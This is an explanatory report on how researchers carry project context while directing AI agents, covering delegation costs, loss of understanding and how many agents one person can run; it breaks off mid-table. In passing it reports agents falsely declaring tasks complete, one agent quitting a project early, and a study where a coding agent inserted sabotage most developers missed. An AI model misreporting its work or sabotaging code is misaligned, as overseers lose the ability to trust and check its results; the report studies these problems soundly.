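# Humans as carriers of project context in partially automated AI research

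## What project context is and how researchers and agents divide the work

In partly automated AI research, people and AI agents share the work of studying and improving AI systems. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading files, writing and running code, and acting on the output. In one common arrangement, a researcher keeps track of the project from week to week and directs agents that carry out bounded tasks.

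In an invented example, a researcher has spent six weeks trying to find out why a change to the training procedure helps small language models but not large ones. The next unit of work would take her 40 hours unaided. Agents could do four parts of it, each of which would take her 8 hours: repeating the comparison at two intermediate model sizes, writing code to find where in training the gain disappears, rerunning an old experiment on repaired data, and checking whether different training settings bring the gain back. She would spend the remaining 8 hours deciding which explanation to pursue and working out what the results mean, which agents cannot do for her. The delegable share, the fraction of the original working time spent on tasks that agents can take over, is 32 hours out of 40, or 80%.

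Whether those four tasks come out right depends partly on things that only she knows. In run 14, an experiment from the third week, a data fault fed the model the same documents repeatedly for part of the run, which made the gain appear to turn into a loss at larger sizes. She found the fault and told one colleague, but the log still looks normal, so an agent asked to fit a curve through all the runs will include run 14.

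### Context, skill and judgement

Her knowledge about run 14 is project context, which is what someone knows about a project from having worked on it, such as past results, dead ends, hidden faults and the reasons for decisions. Writing fast code is a skill that she takes to her next project, where knowing about run 14 will probably be worthless. Research judgement is harder to separate from project context. Choosing the better of two directions draws on taste that she formed over years of other work, but also on remembering that one of them already failed in week two. An agent that picks the wrong direction may lack judgement or may only lack that one fact, and nobody can tell which from the bad choice alone.

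Having access to a project's files is not the same as having its context. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) followed a small scientific team whose people and agents shared a repository of slides, notes, specifications and earlier work. The repository let agents start from accumulated material and draw connections between studies. But it did not highlight changes, agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it mattered, and the discussions that settled questions were often never added. Lindley and colleagues also studied a machine-learning research team, where the trade-offs behind a decision mostly stayed in the memories of the people who had attended the meeting.

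Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) heard the same complaint when they interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organisations for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*. "Some context simply is not in the code," one said, adding that a person can ask the developer why the code looks as it does, but the model cannot. Both studies are small and rely largely on interviews, so they show that some context goes unrecorded, but not how much.

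### The newcomer and the diary

Two thought experiments help define project context. In the newcomer test, an equally able researcher who joined this morning replaces the current one. Skill, general judgement and the files are unchanged, so anything that now goes slower or goes wrong does so because of missing context.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, once ran something close to this test. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* describes how outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in one of METR's code repositories. The contractors may also have been less skilled, so missing context may not explain the whole gap. Language models did about as well on these issues as METR's other results would predict when compared with the contractors' times, but looked much weaker when compared with the maintainers' times.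 The critique concludes that METR has been measuring the wrong thing, since most software work depends on familiarity with the project. That seems too harsh for delegated tasks, because if the researcher supplies the missing facts, a newcomer's performance is roughly what she needs to know about.

Human newcomers gain project context by working on the project. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) says that new hires begin to complete their onboarding and produce value after about a month, and cites a range from a few weeks to more than a year. Senior hires need to gain context too. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer ezyang imagines a very senior engineer whom a large company has just hired to lead a multi-year initiative. She starts by reading code and documents, talking to people and taking on small starter tasks.

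In the diary test, the departing researcher also leaves a perfect diary, which records every result, every fault she found (including the one in run 14) and her reasons for every decision. The test is to identify what her successor still does not know after reading it.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied real cases of this problem for decades. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build a new type of gas laser, and met nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked there. Collins gives one reason in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, but a circuit diagram does not show lengths. Builders who had only the diagram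 naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up from it, and their lasers did not work.

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, sorts such gaps into five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge: the writer keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it.
- Mismatched salience: writer and reader attend to different things, so the writer never thinks to mention what the reader needs.
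- Ostensive knowledge: people can convey it only by showing or pointing.
- Unrecognised knowledge: the writer does something a certain way without realising that it matters.
- Uncognizable knowledge: people exercise an ability, such as forming grammatical sentences, without knowing how they do it.

Collins's case is the measurement of a sapphire crystal's quality factor, which expresses how slowly its vibrations die away. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for about twenty years. Nobody elsewhere got much beyond 50 million until June 1999, when a Glasgow group passed 100 million after exchanging visits with Moscow. The Glasgow physicists had tended to accept a value once several runs in a morning agreed, while their Russian visitor would go on for days, varying the set-up by tiny amounts. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and made his exploratory runs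 in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. A published diagram did show a very short thread, but readers could easily assume the drawing was schematic. Collins classes the thread and the vacuum as concealed knowledge or mismatched salience. He found no sign that uncognizable knowledge passed between the two groups, and much of what Glasgow lacked would have fitted on a page if anyone had known it needed to be written down.

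*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group of programmers who set out to extend a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) written by another group. They had the annotated program text, extensive design notes and access to the first group. Even so, in several of their major proposals they ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have wrecked the design. The first group spotted the problems instantly.

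Naur concluded that the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory of the program, cannot be put into writing. Mill's *Peter Naur* reproduces a passage in which Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish that theory from documentation alone. As Miller notes, even sympathetic readers such as the computer scientist Donald Knuth reject this part of the argument, and the compiler story does not really support it. The documents contained the crucial facts, but their readers did not use them.

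A diary can therefore fail because the writer left something out or because the reader does not use what it contains. In the example, the researcher may distrust any run whose early progress looks unusually smooth without having noticed that she does, in which case her diary will not mention it. Computational work probably loses less in this way than work in a laser laboratory, since code and logs automatically record most of what happened, though not which parts matter.

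### Why an agent can finish a long task and start the next one uninformed

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beyond what it learned in training, it can use only what is in its context window, which holds a fixed maximum number of tokens. Each new session starts with an empty window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

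The usual remedy is for the agent to write its findings in a file, so that a later session can search the files and load what looks relevant. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on how far this could go, supposes a task that uses about 500,000 tokens and leaves about 1,000 tokens of notes. The agent has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the next task will need, so what seems salient to it may not match what matters later. Keeping and loading everything doesn't solve the problem. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that surplus material can bury what matters, and some teams deliberately keep the agent's context as small as they can.

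Some project context is lost without anyone noticing. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a veteran software engineer says that besides finished code, a subtask can give him new knowledge of the codebase, a useful testing trick, or a small hint that, together with twenty others, may make him rethink his approach. If a separate agent does the subtask and its memory is not kept, these lessons are lost. For example, an agent rerunning an old experiment may see an odd fluctuation in the results that has no bearing on its instructions. If the researcher had done the work herself, she might have remembered the fluctuation two weeks later, when it explained something.

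Longer tasks do not solve this problem. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage rather than how long the agent runs, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

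The tasks are also low-context, by which METR (2026) means isolated and requiring no prior knowledge of a codebase. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer 2 hours. So the measurements can put all four of the 8-hour tasks within an agent's range without showing that the agent could use on Tuesday what it learned on Monday. A short-horizon agent is an AI system that can finish bounded tasks alone but does not build up knowledge of a project over weeks or months. The name refers to that knowledge, so such an agent may well have a time horizon of a day or more.

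The agent lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from its own experience after deployment. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that periodic retraining on records of past sessions is weaker, because it improves the model's general understanding of the world but not its knowledge of the current situation. On that view, next month's model might write better analysis code and still know nothing about run 14. ezyang sees three ways to get context into an agent. People can write it all into the prompt for each new project, they can instruct the agent to find it, which may mean talking to staff, or, with continual learning, the agent can learn it on the job. Learning on the job would often be slow, since nobody can gain experience of releasing a feature before it is released. People disagree about whether continual learning is close.

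### Who does what

The researcher supplies continuity until agents have it. She chooses the question, cuts it into tasks, and writes into each brief any information the agent could not find for itself, such as the need to leave out run 14. Agents then work for hours, perhaps several at once, and she checks their results and revises her picture of the project. All this takes active time from her, which the 8 hours in the example do not include. Some teams have agents pause when a task depends on something nobody wrote down, so that a developer can find the person who knows. In a survey of 80 builders by Lyu and colleagues, 83.5% rated this practice effective.

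People also carry project context imperfectly. Lindley and colleagues observed a scientific team in which an agent asked the group questions one at a time, and three members gave three different answers to the same question.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes two views of AI in research. Some observers regard it as a mundane extension of existing software tools, and others as a sign that fully automated AI research is on the way. The division of work between researchers and agents lies between these views. With a typing aid, the researcher still does every task herself, only faster. Under full automation, agents would carry the project context as well as do the tasks.

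*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two attempts at something like full automation, in which agents ran entire projects. Both runs spent less than half of their budget for model use. In one, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never revised its approach again, though 110 hours remained. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. The paper attributes this to poor calibration about how much an agent can do in an hour, which is closer to a lack of judgement than a lack of project context. Supplying context alone would not have fixed these runs, but a supervising researcher could at least have told the agents to carry on.

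Anthropic's account of its own research fits this division of labour. In April 2026, the company said that its acceleration from AI was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted in Kwa, 2026).

How much faster can research go when people carry the context and agents do the bounded tasks? If agents cannot acquire and use project context as long-serving researchers do (the context barrier), would that limit the speedup permanently or only until someone overcomes the barrier? Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output per working hour. Progress speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of a company's overall AI progress. That pace also depends on computing power, as Kwa stresses, so researchers can become more than twice as productive while the company's progress falls well short of doubling.

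## What it costs to brief an agent, check its work and stay informed

The attention cost of a delegated task is the time a researcher actively spends briefing the agent, answering its questions, checking the result and taking it in. It excludes hours when the agent works and she does something else. The time she spends depends a good deal on project context, because she has to pass some of that context on to the agent and needs the rest to recognise a wrong answer.

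### One task from brief to result

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) divide the supervision of a coding agent into seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. They started from a five-stage framework by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots. They watched 19 experienced developers work with agents for about 40 minutes each on tasks from their own projects, then asked each one to draw a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. They revised the stages until new diagrams added nothing, then used the stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. The developers had seen Sheridan's stages before drawing, which may have made their diagrams more similar to his framework.

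The stages carry over to research fairly well. The first of the four tasks in the example is to repeat the comparison at two intermediate model sizes. In the Plan stage, the researcher decides that this task is worth delegating and writes the brief. She specifies the two sizes, the training settings to hold fixed, the number of repeat runs and what counts as finished, and she notes that run 14 must be left out. Some developers have the agent interview them about the plan before it starts work, which brings out assumptions they had forgotten to state.

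While the agent works, she can watch it (Monitor) or do something else (Wait). The agent also asks her questions during this time. For example, it might ask whether the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, should stay the same at both sizes.

Then she reviews the result. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan never captures all of his intent and that the agent guesses the rest. He can see those guesses only when he reviews the work. Reviewing is also what developers write about most. Of the 1,114 excerpts that Park and colleagues took from their first 30 threads, 366 concerned Review, against 204 for Plan and 40 for Manual Fix. These figures count remarks, so they are a poor measure of how many hours each stage takes.

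If something is wrong, she can send the agent back with a correction (Teach) or fix it herself (Manual Fix). Developers tend to fix things by hand when typing the instruction would take longer than making the change. Once the result is right, she may add a line about run 14 to the project notes so that the next agent starts with it (the optional Update Assets stage).

Sheridan's last stage was Learn, in which the supervisor updates her own understanding. Park and colleagues replaced it with Update Assets because the developers were recording what they had learned in files for their agents. A researcher still has to learn from the results herself. She ordered the two new points on the curve to find out which explanation they favour, and she has to work that out before she can choose the next task.

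### When delegating pays

Delegating a task to an agent is worthwhile when briefing the agent, checking its work and making the expected corrections take less of a researcher's time than doing the task herself. METR used nearly the same rule in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, so it timed people grading agents' solutions.

Suppose she spends 20 minutes on the brief, 10 minutes on questions, and 30 minutes checking the result and taking it in. The task then takes one hour of her attention instead of the eight hours she would have needed to do it herself. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

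That hour assumes that the first attempt succeeds. If one attempt in three fails, her average time depends on how she deals with failures.

| What she does after a failed attempt | Her average time for the task |
|---|---|
| Keeps the brief and repeats only the questions and checking | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Spends another full hour on each new attempt | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Gives up on the agent and does the task herself | 3 hours 40 minutes |

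The first two figures follow from an average of 1.5 attempts per success. The third is the hour she spent on the agent plus a one-in-three chance of eight hours' work.

More generally, let A be the amount of her time that one attempt takes, p the chance that it succeeds, and H the time she would need to do the task herself. Retrying until something works takes A/p of her time on average, while taking over after one failure takes A + (1 − p)H. Both are smaller than H exactly when A is smaller than pH. With a success rate of two in three, delegating the 8-hour task therefore saves her time if each attempt takes less than 5 hours and 20 minutes of it. For a 30-minute task the limit is only 20 minutes, which a brief and a careful check can easily use up. Long tasks leave far more time for briefing and checking, as long as agents succeed at them about as often.

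The retry figures are also calculated as if each attempt had the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But an agent that fails because the brief left out a fact will probably keep failing until the researcher works out which fact is missing. The next attempt is then more likely than average to succeed.

Errors she misses can waste much more time than errors she catches. If missing a wrong curve would waste a 40-hour week, a 2% chance of missing it adds 48 minutes to the task's average time, nearly doubling the original hour. Cutting the 30 minutes of checking is therefore a poor way to save time on results that later work will build on.

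Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers for the research group Epoch AI. The four who discussed reliability all said that people would have to inspect an unreliable agent's work, which could take long enough to cancel the benefit. Some engineers now report this from experience. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on coding agents, 67 respondents described how they had lost time. About half (49%) named wrong or low-quality output, 21% named prompting and steering, and 18% named verification. One wrote that beyond a certain point, prompting and reviewing take more time than they save. But respondents who reported losing time did not rate their overall productivity any lower, so delegation was probably still worthwhile for most of them.

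A more explicit brief can make an agent's work easier to check. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compares ordinary prompts with explicit contracts, which set out the task, the agent's authority and what it has to hand back. Across 64 agent runs and 192 blinded reviews of small tasks, the contracts made the work easier to review but no more likely to be correct. Runs with contracts took 38% longer and used 13% more tokens. The agent spends that extra time, so a researcher with other work to do would usually accept it in exchange for easier review.

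### How much difference context makes

The finding that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a repository's regular maintainers is based on very few cases. METR took five issues from one of its own code repositories, split one of them in two, and has times from both groups for only four of the resulting six. A contractor needed 81 minutes for a repair that took a maintainer 5. Another spent 113 minutes on a change that took a maintainer 20, and the work still needed corrections before METR could use it.

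Some of the gap was due to ordinary skill, since contractors often didn't know the tools or statistical methods the code used. The AI models in the same test (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) knew the tools but struggled with the surrounding codebase. One issue asked for simple comments in ten files, which took maintainers less than five minutes, and the models failed at it in about 30 attempts. These models all date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents.

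Newcomers take several times as long as people who already know the project, but that multiple should also shrink as tasks get longer. An hour spent learning the codebase is much longer than a five-minute repair. On a month-long project, a newcomer might need another month to learn the background, which would double the time rather than multiply it by 16.

METR's grading times are perhaps more useful here, because they show how context affects checking. Maintainers, who knew the project, took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, and their grades agreed closely with one another (correlations of 88% to 91%). Contractors took more than twice as long, at 8 minutes, and agreed much less (50% to 60%). But three of the six issues took a maintainer only 5 minutes to resolve, so at the maintainers' average grading time, checking two attempts would have taken longer than resolving the issue.

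A randomised trial from early 2025 found that AI tools slowed down developers who knew their code very well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average. The developers listed real issues they meant to resolve and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial covered 246 issues, which took about two hours each. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

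Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their repositories so well that AI had little to add. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of issue they knew best.
- The repositories were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average.
- The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
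- The tools lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay for the sake of an old data format, and found this kind of thing very hard to convey to the model.

The break-even rule makes this result less surprising. An expert working on her own code has a small H because she works fast. Her A is large because most of what makes her fast is knowledge that she would have to write down. In early 2025, p was also low. The same developers found AI useful for unfamiliar work. One who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code) estimated that AI had saved him three hours.

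Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be sure of any single factor. The trial is also dated. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor, and only later uplift studies can show how much AI helps today. The explanation probably still holds: an expert who knows her project gains less from a given tool than a newcomer does.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to know the task. Novices' sessions reached verified success, meaning apparent success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28%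 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent on average, compared with 5 for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%.

The two findings are compatible. Becker and colleagues compared experts using AI to the same experts working without it, while Anthropic compared experts using AI to novices using AI. Someone who knows the project can be the best person to direct an agent and still gain less from using one, because she was already fast.

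Anthropic compared sessions involving the same kind of work, from the same month and with similar estimated value, but the result is still a correlation. A model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. The expertise ratings also mix knowledge of a field with knowledge of a particular project. Nearly all the gain came between novice and intermediate users, with little more for experts. A working grasp of the subject seems to be enough in sessions this short (about four prompts each).

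### How agents go wrong without context

An agent that lacks context usually assumes that normal practice applies, which is why it would include run 14 in the curve. If the researcher has developed her own way of measuring the gain, the agent may revert to the standard method, which appears far more often in its training data. It can do this even when the project notes describe her method, so she has to keep referring the agent to the notes.

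The damage grows when agents build on each other's conclusions. Suppose run 14 misleads the agent into writing in the project notes that the change harms large models. A second agent, whose job is to find training settings that bring the gain back, reads the note and tries only settings that might repair a loss. A third leaves out the largest size because the question looks settled. Each agent may do its task competently, but all their results depend on one bad run. To find that run, the researcher would have to trace the error back through several layers of work that look fine.

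Polished reports make such errors harder to see. If the agent writes that the gain fades with size and then reverses, as one theory predicts, she has an explanation before she has looked at the data. She would probably do better to ask first for the plot and the numbers, without interpretation. An outlying point would immediately remind her of run 14.

Developers describe similar trouble in ordinary software work. A Reddit user quoted by Park and colleagues complains that over long sessions the agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions". In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, 41% said agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often got output that was plausible but wrong. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was the activity they most often rated as very or extremely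 demanding (59%). Yet 83% said agents had reduced their workload.

A second agent reviewing the same files would have no better chance than the first of noticing the problem in the example, because the code that fits the curve contains no defect and the log of run 14 looks normal. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human inspection of code is no longer worth the time. Its reasons are that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, that agents can examine every file and every change, and that agents miss fewer and fewer of the defects a person would have caught. This may well be right about defects that are visible in the code.

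Many developers already split the work this way. They let agents go through several rounds of review, often with models from different companies, and then look at what is left. This could considerably shorten the researcher's 30 minutes of checking, but she would still have to do the checks that depend on unwritten context until she wrote that context down.

### Whether people keep their context once they stop doing the work

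The researcher knows about run 14 because she did the early work herself. If agents do most of the work from now on, she may know much less about week twelve than she did about week three. Her briefs would then leave out more, her checks would catch less, and each task would take more of her attention.

Two of the eight researchers whom Owen interviewed raised this worry in 2024, saying that researchers need to be closely familiar with the details of an implementation to understand their results and think of new hypotheses. One doubted that research could benefit at all from automating implementation. For anything truly new, he said, good research includes "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make", and keeping track of those decisions for when something breaks.

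*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes the likely mechanism. Writing code, even messy code, takes enough effort that the writer forms at least a partial mental model of it. Someone who accepts generated code can skip that effort and never form one. The paper calls a team's loss of shared understanding cognitive debt because, like financial debt, it lets people move faster now but burdens them later.

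Three experiments from 2026 measured something close to this. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes the most direct one, in which 35 students, academics and developers were given three small programming tasks. Each person wrote one solution alone, produced another with a language model in a chat window, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted faults in all three pieces of code and asked the participants to find them.

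| Code | Share of faults found | Time per fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the model's help | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants understood code they had produced with the model less well than code they had written themselves, but a good deal better than a stranger's. Memory seems to explain part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code from the model.

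Using the model saved participants much more time than it later lost them. They finished the programming in about 14 and a half minutes instead of almost 25, and later spent 30 seconds longer looking for faults. But they also missed more faults, and in research a missed fault can waste far more than ten minutes. Oertel and colleagues also used tiny tasks and tested people shortly after they had finished them.

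Agents may harm understanding more than chat tools do, since they leave the user less work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and with more accurate results, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

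Balepur and colleagues then took the agent away and asked everyone to extend their game using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who let everything through, but still less than the chatbot group did on average. Each of these subgroups had only six or seven students, and those who approved changes file by file also knew more about web programming to begin with.

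The third experiment tested how well people learn a new skill, not how well they know a project. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. According to Anthropic, those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, and the AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The group without AI ran into more errors, and working through them seems to have taught them how the library behaves. If the same holds for projects, a researcher who hands all the debugging to agents gives up one of the main ways she would have learned about something like run 14.

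All three experiments tested people within hours, and none involved researchers on a long project. Evidence from working teams covers longer periods but relies on what people report. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) surveyed practitioners, 64.2% of whom named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge. Some of the builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that code now arrives faster than they can understand it, and that their teams knowingly accept this. When the code breaks and nobody can explain why, they ask an agent to find the fault.

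### Catching up with the help of agents

A researcher who has lost track of last week's work can ask an agent to explain the code, list what changed and point out the decisions it made. Nineteen of the 20 people interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* said that they build their understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, and 15 of them do so by asking AI for explanations. The Decoder reported that developers in the skill experiment who asked the AI for explanations, or asked it only conceptual questions, kept their ability to learn.

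Catching up takes some time, but not much. If the researcher spent an extra 15 minutes on each of her four tasks having an agent explain what it had done, the attention each task required would rise from 60 to 75 minutes, still a small fraction of eight hours. On this view, the loss of understanding somewhat reduces the benefit of delegation but doesn't eliminate it. Better tools might shorten the time needed to catch up. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), for example, presents an interface that draws a codebase as a graph, which developers can inspect and change while an agent works on it.

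Explanations are limited because they mostly answer questions that someone thought to ask. The researcher would ask why the curve bends, but she wouldn't ask about an odd fluctuation she never saw.

Some developers deal with this by still doing part of the work themselves. One wrote on Reddit that he periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". For the researcher, this would take much more time than asking for explanations. Doing one of her four tasks by hand would take seven hours longer than delegating it, so she would want to choose the one where she most expects to be surprised.

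## How many agents one researcher can direct

While an agent spends three hours on one task, the researcher can brief a second agent on another. Her fan-out is the number of agents she can keep usefully busy at once. Roboticists coined the term in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots, and their method of calculating it applies to AI agents with few changes.

### The formula and a worked example

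Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related the number of robots one person can operate to how long a robot stays active and how long the person has to interact with it. In its simplest form, the formula is

fan-out = T/A + 1

where T is the time an agent works unattended and A is the attention it then needs. While one agent runs for T hours, the researcher can attend to T/A others, and the extra 1 is the agent that is running. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called T the neglect time and used it to measure how autonomous a robot is.

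Suppose each agent runs for 3 hours and then needs 1 hour of attention, which is what briefing, questions and checking took in the earlier example. The researcher can attend to three other agents while the first one runs, so her fan-out is 4. She finishes one task per hour of attention. Each task would have taken her 8 hours, so the delegated work goes at most eight times as fast as it would if she did it herself. (This leaves out the work she can't delegate.)

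A high fan-out is not a sign of high output. If her agents were twice as fast, T would fall to 1.5 hours and fan-out to 2.5, but she would still finish one task an hour, because each task would still take an hour of her attention. If they took 7 hours per task, she could keep eight of them busy and would still finish one task an hour.

Speed matters to someone who runs only one or two agents. The table shows how many hours' worth of delegated work the agents finish per hour of real time.

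| Agents | 3-hour runs | 1.5-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 or more | 8 | 8 |

Once her attention is the limit, output is H/A, where H is again her unaided time for the task. She can raise it only by spending less attention per unit of work. If she cut the hour per task to 30 minutes, output would double to 16. Handing out 16-hour tasks would also double it, if they took no longer to brief and check.

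### Waiting, switching and losing track

The formula describes ideal conditions. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula assumes the operator attends to the robots in sequence, with no false alarms. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect times to predict a robot team's performance, and also had to assume that the robots were independent in certain ways.

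Agents on a research project finish at irregular times, so three may need the researcher at once and then none for an hour. A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that run times and attention times vary randomly around the same averages of 3 hours and 1 hour, with many short ones and a few very long ones. Four agents then keep her busy only 79% of the time, and output is 6.4 times her unaided pace instead of 8. With six agents, output rises to 7.6 times her unaided pace, but each finished task waits an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes for her. Leaving an agent idle usually matters little, but the delay matters more when she needs the result to decide what to do next.

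Her hour of attention is also split across three visits to the task, for the brief, the questions and the checking, and she works on something else in between. If she loses 10 minutes per task to switching, the task takes 70 minutes of her time and the speedup falls from 8 to about 6.9. If she loses 10 minutes on each of the three visits, it falls to 5.3.

An interruption generally disrupts people less when they can choose when to deal with it, unless a few seconds matter. An agent that saves its questions for a natural break may therefore take less of a researcher's attention, although it will wait longer for answers.

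The formula also treats A as fixed, but A probably rises with the number of agents, because the researcher remembers less about each one. Suppose every additional agent adds 5 minutes to the attention each task needs. With four agents, a task takes 75 minutes and the speedup is 6.4. A fifth agent would lower the speedup to 6.

A researcher can't keep up by watching the agents work. Coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second and adults read about 5, according to figures that *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) collects from other studies. The paper also cites an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, most often because they had barely reviewed the code.

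### How many agents people run in practice

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents, mostly engineers and research interns at their own organisation. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. One had delegated small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. Interviewees typically opened a second session because they were tired of waiting for the first.

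All 14 interviewees said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. One returned to a window and "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot". Others found that an agent had been waiting some time for an answer. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but people also missed them most often. Another interviewee had let agents do overlapping work in one repository, and reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

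In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. METR used a language model to estimate, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts. It divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent, and found that people finished the assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. Those who ran more agents at once tended to save more time.

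| Staff member | Average main agents at once | Time savings factor | Factor per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| D | 1.17 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The last column, which is the third divided by the second, is two and a half times as high for A as for G. It would be roughly constant if running more agents were the whole explanation. A's working habits may explain the difference. He puts a lot of effort into detailed plans and instructions for verifying the result, after which his agents sometimes run for one to three hours or more without him. This reduces the attention he gives each unit of work, which should be what matters according to the formula. He often has more than ten terminal sessions open, but on average only 2.3 main agents were active at any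 time.

METR regards these factors as a soft upper bound on the staff's productivity gain. People often use agents for work they would otherwise skip. In one sample of eight code changes by a single staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. The model's estimates were also mostly higher than people's own, and METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison.

METR counted a person as working in any 10-minute window in which they typed a message. Half an hour spent reading a result without typing would not have counted, so the method may miss much of the time spent checking. The link between running more agents and saving more time is also only a correlation among seven people. Still, METR notes that developers in its 2025 randomised trial resolved one issue at a time, so the trial may have understated what people gain from running agents in parallel.

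Long and colleagues ran a much smaller but controlled experiment. They built ParallelPilot, a tool that suggests which tasks can run in parallel, logs what each agent does and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers, most fairly new to parallel agents, worked on two small web applications, one with the tool and one without. Each application had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

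| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
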